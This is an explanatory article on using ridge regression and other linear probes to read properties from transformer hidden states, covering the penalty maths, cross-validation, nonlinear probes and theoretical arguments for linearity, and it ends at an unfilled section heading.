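# Ridge regression as a linear probe for transformer representations, and what linear probes miss

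## What is a ridge-regression probe, and what does its penalty do?

A ridge-regression probe is a linear model that predicts a quantity, such as a city's latitude or a person's birth year, from the activations of a neural network such as a language model, meaning the numbers the network computes internally. Researchers usually fit a probe to find out whether the activations contain that quantity. They leave the network frozen, record its activations for many inputs, and look for a weighted sum of them that predicts the quantity. Ridge regression, one way of choosing the weights, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty affects both the weights and how well the probe predicts.

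The networks here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each vector, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In Llama-2-7B, an open language model used in many probing papers, each hidden state has 4096 coordinates. These coordinates are unlabeled, and information about a property such as latitude may be spread across all of them.

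### The dataset, the two directions and the score

A probing dataset is a table with one row per token or per name. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a typical use of ridge probes, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2 models. They saved the hidden state of each name's last token at every layer and paired it with the place's latitude and longitude. They used the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole name. For one layer of the 7B model, this gives a matrix $X$ with 39,585 rows and 4096 columns, and a target $y$ with two numbers per row, the latitude and longitude.

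A probe can predict in either direction across such a table. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call a model that predicts a property from hidden states a decoding probe, and a model that predicts hidden states from named features an encoding probe. Neuroscientists have long used the second kind on brain recordings. The features in *Beyond Decodability* included the speaker's identity, the pitch of the voice and a word's part of speech, and the target was the whole 768-number hidden state of a speech or text transformer. Both kinds of probe use the same ridge formula. An encoding probe fits a separate weighted sum of the features for each coordinate of the hidden state. The explanation below uses decoding probes because one target is easier to follow than 768.

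A probe with thousands of weights can match accidental patterns in the rows used to fit it. Researchers therefore split the table: they fit the probe on training rows and score it on test rows that played no part in the fit. Shen and colleagues used an 80:20 split. For numerical targets the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for row $i$ and $\bar y$ is the mean of the target. This is the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the mean every time gives 0. On test rows the score can fall below 0, because a bad probe can do worse than the mean. The remainder, $1 - R^2$, is the unexplained variance, which Shen and colleagues report as the reconstruction error of their encoding probes. A high $R^2$ can still leave sizeable errors. At $R^2 = 0.8$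 the typical error is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of the target's standard deviation.

### Where the two halves came from

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a general tool for studying deep networks. Alain and Bengio worked with networks that classified images. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the image's class from that layer's numbers alone, and they kept these probes from affecting the network's own training. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, which means the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A poor score therefore reflects the layer rather than an unlucky fit.

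Alain and Bengio worried about overfitting. Some early layers of their networks produced a few million numbers per image, and a probe with that many inputs could fit random labels, which would make its score meaningless. Their remedy was to use fewer inputs, such as a fixed random subset. Ridge regression keeps all the inputs and penalizes large weights instead.

The method is much older and came out of chemical engineering. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, dealt with industrial data in which the inputs rise and fall together. On such data, ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimises only squared error, gave weights that were far too large and sometimes had the wrong sign. An engineer could still use the fitted formula as a black box for prediction and warn colleagues not to read the weights as effects, but Hoerl and Kennard thought this warning "a useless caution in practice".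 They wanted the weights to make sense, in addition to getting predictions, and people who use a probe's weights as a direction in the network want much the same thing.

### The ridge formula

Subtract the mean from every column of $X$ and from $y$, so that the probe needs no intercept in what follows. Ridge regression then picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

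The first term is the sum of squared prediction errors over the $n$ training rows. The second is the sum of squared weights, multiplied by a number $\lambda$, the penalty strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives $-2X^\top(y - Xw) + 2\lambda w = 0$, and solving for $w$ gives

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0$ this is OLS, provided that the inverse exists. It fails to exist when one coordinate is an exact combination of others, or when there are more coordinates than rows. Any positive $\lambda$ repairs this, because it adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ and so lifts all of them above zero.

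*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) collects other ways of arriving at the same weights, including two that help intuition. The first adds an artificial row to the dataset for each coordinate, at a distance $\sqrt\lambda$ along that coordinate's axis and with a target of zero, then runs OLS on the enlarged dataset. The added rows act as artificial evidence that moving along any axis doesn't change the target. The second assumes, before seeing the data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the noise in the target has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and the weights have variance $\sigma_\beta^2$, the best estimate of the weights is the ridge solution with $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_\beta^2$. A large $\lambda$ therefore corresponds to a strong prior belief that the weights are small.

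### The weight on each direction

The penalty's effect on each direction is easier to see using principal components than in the matrix formula. Principal components are perpendicular axes for the hidden states. The first points in the direction where the hidden states vary most, the second in the direction where they vary most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The coordinates along these axes are uncorrelated across the dataset. Changing to these axes is only a rotation, so the length of the weight vector, and therefore the penalty, stays the same.

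Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, use these axes to work out what a probe does one direction at a time. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the cross terms in the squared error vanish and the problem splits into separate problems with a single weight each. Write $z_j$ for the position of row $j$ along one principal direction. The weight $w$ on that direction minimises

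$$\sum_j (w z_j - y_j)^2 + \lambda w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j y_j$. Dividing both sides by $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, y)}{\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda/n} .$$

OLS divides the covariance by the variance alone. The ridge weight is therefore the OLS weight multiplied by $\mathrm{var}(z)/(\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda/n)$. This fraction is close to 1 when the variance is much larger than $\lambda/n$ and close to 0 when it is much smaller.

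In a finite sample, a direction with no real relation to the target will still by chance have a covariance with it of around $\sigma_z \sigma_y/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations along the direction and of the target. OLS divides this covariance by $\sigma_z^2$ and gets a weight of around $\sigma_y/(\sigma_z \sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ shrinks. Ridge divides it by at least $\lambda/n$, so the ridge weight is at most around $\sigma_z \sigma_y \sqrt n/\lambda$, which goes to zero as $\sigma_z$ shrinks.

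Every irrelevant direction adds the same small amount of noise to OLS predictions, because the chance weight times the spread $\sigma_z$ is $\sigma_y/\sqrt n$, whatever the direction's variance. The noise in the weights is less even, and the directions with the least variance dominate the weight vector.

A two-direction example shows the sizes involved. Let $\lambda/n = 0.1$.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
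|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the target | 2 | 0.02 |
| OLS weight | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 |
| Ridge weight | 2 / 4.1 ≈ 0.49 | 0.02 / 0.11 ≈ 0.18 |
| Share of the OLS weight kept | 0.976 | 0.091 |

OLS gives direction 2 four times the weight of direction 1, although direction 2 explains very little of the target. The variance that a direction explains is its squared covariance with the target divided by its own variance, which is 1 for direction 1 and 0.04 for direction 2. The OLS weight vector lies 76° from direction 1, mostly along direction 2, while the ridge vector lies only 20° from direction 1. Two probes can point in very different directions and still predict almost equally well. Here, the explained variance on the training rows drops only from 1.04 with OLS to about 1.01 with ridge.

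Whether ridge has removed noise or signal here depends on the number of rows. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 2 and the table has 100 rows. Chance alone would then give direction 2 a covariance of about $0.1 \times 2/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$, which matches the value in the example, so there is no reason to trust that value. With 10,000 rows, the chance value would be 0.002, and a covariance of 0.02 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The same $\lambda$ also shrinks the weight less on the larger table, because the divisor contains $\lambda/n$. At $\lambda = 10$, increasing the number of rows from 100 to 10,000 lowers $\lambda/n$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and raises the ridge weight on direction 2 from 0.18 to 1.8.

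The shares in the last line of the table add up to a useful quantity, the effective number of parameters (or degrees of freedom). For OLS, as *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) sets out, this number is simply the count of coordinates. For ridge it is

$$\sum_i \frac{\mathrm{var}_i}{\mathrm{var}_i + \lambda/n} ,$$

which here is 0.976 + 0.091, or about 1.07. The ridge probe has two weights but roughly the freedom of a probe with one. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) adds 1 for the intercept, which carries no penalty, and on that count the example has 2.07 effective parameters.

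### Why hidden states need a penalty

Correlation between coordinates creates directions with little variance. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the principal component along their sum has a variance of 1.99 and the one along their difference has a variance of 0.01. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, including many such near-duplicates, so the variances of its principal components span a very wide range. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues measured a variance of 25,570 along the top component. Their OLS probe for people's birth years at that layer pointed in a direction with a variance of 0.02.

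Most of these components had little to do with birth year. Using 8000 prompts, Emneby and colleagues found that 3976 of the 4096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Some of those 3976 may still be weakly related to it, since sampling noise can obscure a weak relation, but OLS gives each of them a weight regardless. With 4096 components and 8000 prompts, OLS would explain about half the training variance of a target made of random numbers.

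The OLS probe fit the training rows more closely than a ridge probe did, but it predicted the test rows less accurately. On an 80/20 split, its mean squared error was 0.05 on the training rows and 0.38 on the test rows, compared with 0.27 and 0.28 for the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues had scaled birth year to a variance of 1, so these test errors correspond to an $R^2$ of roughly 0.62 for OLS and 0.72 for ridge.

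OLS is least reliable when the number of coordinates is close to the number of rows. In a simulation with 100 rows, Hastie increased the number of inputs and found that the test error of the unpenalised fit rose sharply as the count approached 100, where the fit can only just pass through every training point. Past 100, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training rows perfectly. Hastie used the shortest one, and the test error fell again. The test error of a well-tuned ridge fit stayed fairly flat throughout. Small probing datasets often have about as many rows as coordinates, because a few thousand is a normal number of both labelled examples and hidden-state coordinates.

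The penalty biases the weights toward zero. If the target depends on a direction, ridge will on average recover only the fraction $\mathrm{var}/(\mathrm{var} + \lambda/n)$ of its true weight. In the two-direction example, ridge would shrink a real effect along direction 2 by 91%, just as it shrinks noise. But the penalty also makes the weights vary less from one sample to the next. Hoerl and Kennard proved that, when the data follow a linear model, some positive penalty always brings the weights closer to the true ones on average than OLS does. Their proof gives a range of penalties that work, but the range depends on the true weights and the noise, which nobody knows in advance.

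The penalty also does not make probes comparable across hidden states of different widths. Barenholtz (2026) notes in *World Properties without World Models* that a probe's $R^2$ grows with the number of coordinates. To compare transformers with 300-dimensional word vectors, Barenholtz therefore also reduced each set of hidden states to 300 principal components.

### Choosing the penalty strength

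Hoerl and Kennard chose $\lambda$ by eye. They plotted every weight against $\lambda$ in what they called a ridge trace, then picked a value at which the weights had stabilized and had plausible signs, and the training error had not risen too much. This method suits ten or twenty inputs whose meaning an engineer understands, but it doesn't help with 4096 unlabelled coordinates.

Probing studies usually choose $\lambda$ by prediction error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes K-fold cross-validation as a standard choice. The researcher splits the training rows into K parts, fits the probe on all parts but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The researcher then picks the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest total error. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, where each row is its own part. A naive implementation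 would need a separate fit for every row, or tens of thousands of fits for each value of $\lambda$.

Ridge regression has a shortcut. Let $h_i$ be the $i$-th diagonal entry of $X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$. This number, the leverage of row $i$, measures how strongly the row's own target influences its own prediction. As Hastie shows, the error that the probe would make on row $i$ if it had never seen that row is exactly

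$$\frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - h_i} ,$$

so a single fit gives all the leave-one-out errors. One decomposition of $X$ into its principal components then serves for every value of $\lambda$, which makes a search over dozens of values cheap.

Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, proposed a variant that replaces each leverage with the average leverage. The leverages sum to the effective number of parameters, so their average is that number divided by $n$. In the Llama-2-7B result above, the OLS probe has 4096 weights and an intercept and was fitted on 6400 rows, so its average leverage is 4097/6400, or 0.64. Dividing every error by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 multiplies the mean squared error by about 7.7, which raises the training error of 0.05 to about 0.39. Emneby and colleagues measured 0.38 on the test rows, so the parameter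 count is enough to account for nearly all of the gap between training and test error.

Most researchers leave the search for $\lambda$ to software. *RidgeCV*, the ridge routine in the Python library scikit-learn, performs efficient leave-one-out cross-validation by default, but it tries only the values 0.1, 1 and 10 unless the user supplies others. That range can be far too narrow for hidden states. Barenholtz searched 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000, and Shen and colleagues searched powers of ten from 0.001 to 100,000. Emneby and colleagues, who selected $\lambda$ by the effect of interventions on the network instead of by prediction error, chose 10,000 for Llama-2-7B. If the chosen value lies at the edge of the grid, the grid needs extending.

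Leave-one-out also assumes that the omitted row is independent of the rows used in the fit. This is reasonable for a list of distinct names. But when the rows are neighbouring tokens from the same sentences, they share much of their information, and leave-one-out tends to choose too small a penalty. Leaving out whole sentences or documents avoids this.

### Why the scale of the coordinates matters

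OLS predictions do not depend on the units of the inputs. If someone multiplies a coordinate by ten, OLS divides its weight by ten to compensate. Ridge predictions do change, because the smaller weight is penalized less. In the two-direction example, multiplying direction 2 by ten raises its variance to 1 and its covariance to 0.2. Its ridge weight is then 0.2/1.1, or 0.18 per new unit, which is 1.8 per old unit. Although the network is unchanged, the probe now keeps 91% of the OLS weight on that direction instead of 9%.

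Researchers often standardise the coordinates by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *RAPTOR* so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of $\lambda$. They compute the means and standard deviations on the training rows only, so that no information leaks from the test rows into the fit, and afterwards convert the weights back to the original units. Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, but correlated coordinates still produce principal components with little variance, and ridge shrinks those most.

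Standardising may not always be right. A coordinate may vary a lot because the network uses it heavily, and dividing by its standard deviation discards that information. Emneby and colleagues only centred their data. Either choice is defensible, but the two give different penalties even at the same $\lambda$, so the resulting probes' weights may differ.

### Probes for categories

Many properties are categories, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. For these, the counterpart of ridge regression is penalised logistic regression. It also computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, but then passes the sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability between 0 and 1. The weights are chosen to give the correct labels high probability, with the same penalty on squared weights. The solution has no closed formula, but the problem is still convex and a computer solves it quickly.

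Without a penalty, logistic regression has no finite best weights when a flat boundary perfectly separates the two classes in the training rows. Each doubling of that boundary's weights makes every probability more confident and improves the fit. Perfect separation is normal when there are more coordinates than rows, because a flat boundary can then split almost any set of points in any way. Gao and colleagues found that labelled hidden states are often nearly separable in practice too. Any positive penalty keeps the weights finite.

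The size of the penalty matters here too. Gao and colleagues tested logistic probes on six language models and six datasets. Tuning $\lambda$ on validation rows, instead of fixing it in advance, raised accuracy averaged over layers by 3.5 percentage points.

Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are seldom comparable. Gurnee and Tegmark add the penalty to the sum of errors over all rows, while Gao and colleagues add half the penalty to the average error. Scikit-learn's logistic regression uses a parameter C, where a larger C means a weaker penalty, and its documentation equates the ridge penalty with 1/(2C).

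### Nonlinear probes

All the probes so far compute a weighted sum. In a nonlinear probe, the output need not change in proportion to a coordinate, and the effect of one coordinate can depend on another. A small neural network is a common choice. Gurnee and Tegmark used one with a single layer of 256 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. With 4096 coordinates, such a probe has about a million weights, while the linear probe has 4096. Boosted trees are another choice. They add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which splits the rows by whether some coordinate exceeds a threshold. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.

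Kernel ridge regression stays closest to the linear method. The ridge weight vector is always a combination of the training rows, $w = X^\top \alpha$, with one number $\alpha_i$ per row. Substituting this into the ridge formula gives

$$\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \hat y(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i) ,$$

where $k(x, x_i)$ is the inner product of the new hidden state $x$ with training row $x_i$, and $K$ is the table of inner products between all pairs of training rows. So far this is ordinary ridge regression in another form. It becomes nonlinear when the researcher replaces the inner product with a different measure of similarity, such as $\exp(-\|x - x_i\|^2/2s^2)$, which is 1 for identical hidden states and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $s$. The prediction for a new hidden state then depends mostly on the training rows near it, and it can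 follow a curve that no single weighted sum of coordinates could match. The penalty works as before, and leave-one-out cross-validation can choose both $\lambda$ and $s$.

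## Why is the linear probe the standard choice?

Most probing studies use linear probes, even though a kernel method or a small neural network can match almost any pattern that a linear probe's weighted sum can, and many that it can't. Researchers give both practical and theoretical reasons. The practical reasons favour simple probes in general. The theoretical reasons concern how a transformer uses its own hidden states, and they are strongest at the last layer.

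### The practical reasons

Ridge regression has a single best set of weights, but a neural-network probe isn't guaranteed to have one. The neural-network probe's score depends on its random starting weights, the learning rate and when training stops, so a gap of a few points between two layers may be due to how the probes were trained rather than a difference between the layers.

Linear probes were originally meant for comparing layers, which is why Alain and Bengio limited what theirs could extract. A layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so it can't add information about the input. (In a transformer, this holds for the hidden states of all the tokens taken together.) A perfect probe, able to extract everything, would therefore never score better on a later layer than on an earlier one. Alain and Bengio's linear probes did score better with depth, because the later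 layers put the same information into a form that a linear classifier can use. The linear score reflects this change of form, which a perfect probe would miss.

Linear probes also take little compute to fit. For Llama-2-7B, adding the square of every coordinate and the product of every pair would raise the number of weights from 4096 to about 8.4 million. The extra compute adds up when a researcher fits a probe at every layer for dozens of properties.

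The last practical reason is that a linear probe can compute little on its own. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) restates an earlier argument that a sentence's hidden states carry as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself does. A strong enough probe could then work out the grammar from what amounts to the raw text, and its score would reflect the probe's abilities instead of the network's. Researchers check for this problem with control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

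None of these reasons requires linearity. Kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel also has a single solution, and so does ridge regression on squares and products of the features. A decision tree with three splits is weak too. However, a linear probe is convenient because its weights form a single direction in the space of hidden states, which a researcher can use in an intervention.

### Linear reads inside the network

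The last step of a transformer resembles a large set of linear probes. For each token in its vocabulary, the network computes a score as a weighted sum of the entries in the final hidden state, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Alain and Bengio chose linear probes with this kind of last step in mind. They argued that training directly pushes the last hidden layer to make the classes linearly separable, while any linear separability in earlier layers is only a by-product.

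Each layer contains an MLP block, a small neural network that processes every token separately. Each neuron in the block also starts by computing a weighted sum of the hidden state, then applies a nonlinear function to it. A single neuron can therefore pick out a property that lies along one direction of the hidden state in one step, while the network needs more steps to pick out a property stored in a nonlinear form. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2022, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng recount in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

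### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues also popularised the linear representation hypothesis, which in their wording holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input, such as being about dogs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 5 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. Many of these papers do not test the hypothesis and cite it only to justify using linear methods.

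Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the hidden state $h$ is a sum of feature directions,

$$h = \sum_i z_i a_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is its direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds that only a few strengths are nonzero for any one text and that none is negative. The second claim, linear accessibility, is that each feature has a probe vector $b_i$ whose weighted sum $b_i \cdot h$ comes close to $z_i$. A linear probe tests linear accessibility.

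The directions $a_i$ and $b_i$ can differ even when the probe is perfect. Suppose a two-coordinate hidden state stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe for "cat" must give 1 on the first direction and 0 on the second. Its weights must therefore be (1, −0.75), which is 37° away from the direction that stores "cat".

Features can be represented linearly without being linearly accessible. For example, three features could have directions 120° apart in a plane, with at most one feature present in any text. A linear probe for the first feature must output 0 when either of the other two is present and when no feature is present. The other two directions span the plane, so all the probe's weights must be 0 and it can't detect the first feature. A single neuron can detect it by projecting onto the first direction, which gives a positive value for the first feature and negative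 values for the other two, and then replacing negative values with 0.

Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition, and Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions linear probes need to recover the features. Let $m$ be the number of features and $k$ the largest number present at once. With a suitable nonlinear decoder, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. Linear probes need at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the nonlinear decoder and nearly quadruples them for linear probes. In both cases the number of features that can be stored can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition alone doesn't make linear probes fail. Giving the probe a bias and an activation function, as in the three-feature example, helps little at scale. The large saving in dimensions requires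 a more elaborate decoder, such as one that searches for the smallest total of feature strengths that could have produced the hidden state.

The linear representation hypothesis has a logical problem as a justification for linear probes. Its strong version, that networks represent all their features linearly, has known counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Its weak version, that they represent some features linearly, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset, and accepting it if a linear map predicts the feature with an error below a fixed tolerance. But this definition makes the linear probe the test of the hypothesis, so the hypothesis can't also be the reason for trusting the probe. A high $R^2$ also shows little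 about how the model is organised. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that it is compatible both with a model whose main directions of variation encode the property and with one in which the property accounts for very little of the variance.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while those that classified them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Someone who tried only the first definition could have concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

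### Does the architecture force linear structure?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a transformer's design leaves it no choice. They make four assumptions about the network:

- Each layer adds its output to the hidden state.
- The final output weights are a linear map, and so is the step in which an attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, copies content from one token to another.
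- The same weights apply at every position in the text.
- The scores for the next token are weighted sums of the final hidden state.

They then call a feature communicable if it occurs in more than one context and some weighted sum of a linear map's outputs recovers it. Those outputs are themselves weighted sums of the entries of the hidden state $h$, so there is a vector $w$ for which $w \cdot h$ depends only on the feature's value. If two contexts share the same value, their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The information that the linear map extracts about the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

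The proof is short because the definition of a communicable feature already assumes that a single weighted sum recovers the feature in every context, which is what a successful linear probe would show. The theorem explains why a feature that passes through a linear map has a stable direction, but it is not evidence that any particular property, such as sarcasm or birth year, passes through one.

Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the definition. Saurez and colleagues took the hidden states of class names such as "France", subtracted the average over the names, and used the results as ready-made probe directions for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, the best attention head classified 83% of the phrases correctly among five countries and 52% among six emotions. Picking the best head by its accuracy inflates these numbers, but they are still well above the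 20% and 17% expected by chance, so for some properties the direction carries over from the name to the description.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear output step with a small neural network. That network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in exactly the runs where the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, which happened with some random seeds. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a linear output step forces linear structure, while a nonlinear one only permits it. The result also counts against relying on linear probes in the middle of an ordinary transformer, where MLP blocks take the hidden states as input. Saurez and colleagues themselves exclude features that act through nonlinear steps, such as the step that determines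 which tokens an attention head attends to.

### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start from what a probe should be able to do rather than how networks store features. They imagine two models, A and B, that give identical outputs on every input. Anything a researcher can learn about A from its behaviour is equally true of B, so a good probe for A should have an equally good counterpart for B.

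Their first step is to work out how the hidden states of the two models can differ. Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the final hidden states for input $x$, both with $d$ coordinates, and let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the output weights. Identical scores mean that

$$U_A h_A(x) = U_B h_B(x) \quad \text{for every } x .$$

Lee and Kondor assume that the hidden states span all $d$ dimensions and that both weight matrices have rank $d$. They can then pick $d$ independent rows of $U_A$ and the same rows of $U_B$, which gives two invertible square matrices $V_A$ and $V_B$. Solving for $h_B$ gives

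$$h_B(x) = V_B^{-1} V_A\, h_A(x) ,$$

so one fixed matrix converts every final hidden state of A into that of B. If the output step includes biases, a constant shift may come on top. The two sets of hidden states are then related by an affine map, which is an invertible matrix followed by a shift. With some extra conditions, the argument also works when the two models agree only on probabilities, and Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models whose scores nearly agree.

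*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) credits earlier work by Roeder and colleagues with the linear relation between two models with the same outputs, and shows that without the spanning assumption this relation holds only for the part of the hidden state that affects the predictions. The rest can differ nonlinearly between the models, so a linear probe that uses it may succeed on one model and fail on the other.

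The second step is a requirement on the family of probes. If an affine map turns A's hidden states into B's, rewriting any probe in the family for B's coordinates should give another probe in the family. Linear probes with an intercept meet this requirement because rewriting changes only the weights and the intercept, but probes limited to particular coordinates don't. In one of Lee and Kondor's simulations, the $R^2$ of a probe restricted to its 50 most useful squares and products fell to −18.3 when they changed the coordinates and kept the same 50 terms.

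Ridge regression only partly meets the requirement. The family of linear probes is stable under affine maps, but most of these maps involve some rescaling of the coordinates, which changes ridge predictions. Ridge probes on two models with identical outputs can therefore make different predictions at the same $\lambda$.

The third step limits the size of the family. Lee and Kondor count a family as shallow if it consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. Few families pass both tests. With a single coordinate $x$, if the list contains $x^2$, a shift by 1 produces $x^2 + 2x + 1$, so the family must also contain $x$ and the constants. Nothing more is needed, because shifting or stretching a quadratic gives another quadratic. The function $\max(0, x)$, a common activation function in neural networks, fails because each shift moves its kink to a new place, and no finite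 list can produce all the kinks. Lee and Kondor prove that, for any number of coordinates, the only continuous families that pass are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products.

This result depends on Lee and Kondor's definition of shallow. A neural-network probe with 256 neurons can also compute the same function after an affine change of coordinates, since only its first layer of weights has to change. The theorem excludes it because the sum of two such networks can require 512 neurons, so the family doesn't contain all its sums. That is a rather technical reason to rule out a probe, and it also rules out the quadratic probe that did best in their own experiment.

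### A task that needs a product

The experiment used subject–verb agreement in three small models from the open Pythia family. If singular is coded as +1 and plural as −1, a subject and verb agree when the product of their codes is +1. A weighted sum of the codes can't express this, because its average over the two agreeing combinations equals its average over the two disagreeing ones.

Lee and Kondor first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained linear, full quadratic, and restricted quadratic models to predict agreement from these scores. The restricted model multiplies just two weighted sums and adds a linear part. For comparison, they trained a linear and a bilinear model on the raw hidden states, where the bilinear model includes products between the two words' coordinates. They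 measured AUROC, the probability that a random agreeing pair gets a higher score than a random disagreeing pair, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | Linear on scores | Full quadratic on scores | One product on scores | Linear on hidden states | Bilinear on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 0.677 | 0.703 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.639 | 0.694 |
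| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.636 | 0.723 |

The single product beat the linear model by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic model fitted its training pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but did much worse on the test pairs. The linear models did better than chance, probably because singular words are more common. If most agreeing pairs are singular on both sides, a sum can identify them.

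Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb of each pair from different sentences, so the network had never processed the two together. The experiment therefore shows that detecting a property built from two others may require a product even when linear probes can read both parts, but not that Pythia stores agreement in a nonlinear form. For combinations of three properties of a single word, such as being a singular noun that is also the subject, going from degree 1 to degree 2 added only 0.2 to 2.0 points, and degree 3 added at most 0.1.

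The theorem thus supports linear and quadratic probes equally well. Linear probes are a sensible place to start because they are the smallest stable family that can predict anything beyond a constant.

### The middle layers

Lee and Kondor's argument holds exactly only for the hidden state that the output weights act on directly, but linear probes tend to work best in much earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six properties, including truthfulness and refusal, in which linear probes and interventions worked best at layer 15 of 28. They list the reason as an open problem.

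Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the linearity of the last step doesn't carry back to earlier layers, even though each layer only adds a vector to the hidden state. The residual stream is the sequence of hidden states that a token passes through. A late hidden state is the sum of everything that earlier layers added, but each addition depends nonlinearly on the state before it. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ at layer 10, the state at layer 20 doesn't change by $v$, or by any simple function of $v$, because the layers in between now add something different. An MLP block begins with weighted sums, but in Hewitt's view this doesn't make the whole function any more linear. Hewitt grants that the last hidden state is linearly related to the log probabilities of the predictions, up to a constant shared by all tokens, and that adding vectors to earlier states often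 works in practice. Hewitt asks researchers to justify linear methods by such results instead of by the architecture.

Nonlinear reading also means that a network may be able to use information that a linear probe can't find. Pimentel and colleagues therefore propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that would use the information. For the output step, that is a linear probe. An attention head takes weighted sums of two tokens' hidden states and multiplies them to decide how strongly one token attends to the other, so the researchers built a probe with this form and trained it to predict sentences' syntax trees. On BERT, an older transformer, it extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the tree. A more constrained version, modelled on earlier syntax probes, recovered only 23 bits. However, BERT's own attention heads produced no weights that closely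 resembled syntax trees, so the result shows only that an attention head could extract this information.

Matching the probe to the component is harder for MLP blocks, because the matching probe would be a neural network as wide as the block, which could learn many properties by itself. A linear probe avoids that problem, but it detects only what a single neuron could detect before its activation function.

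## What structure does a linear probe miss?

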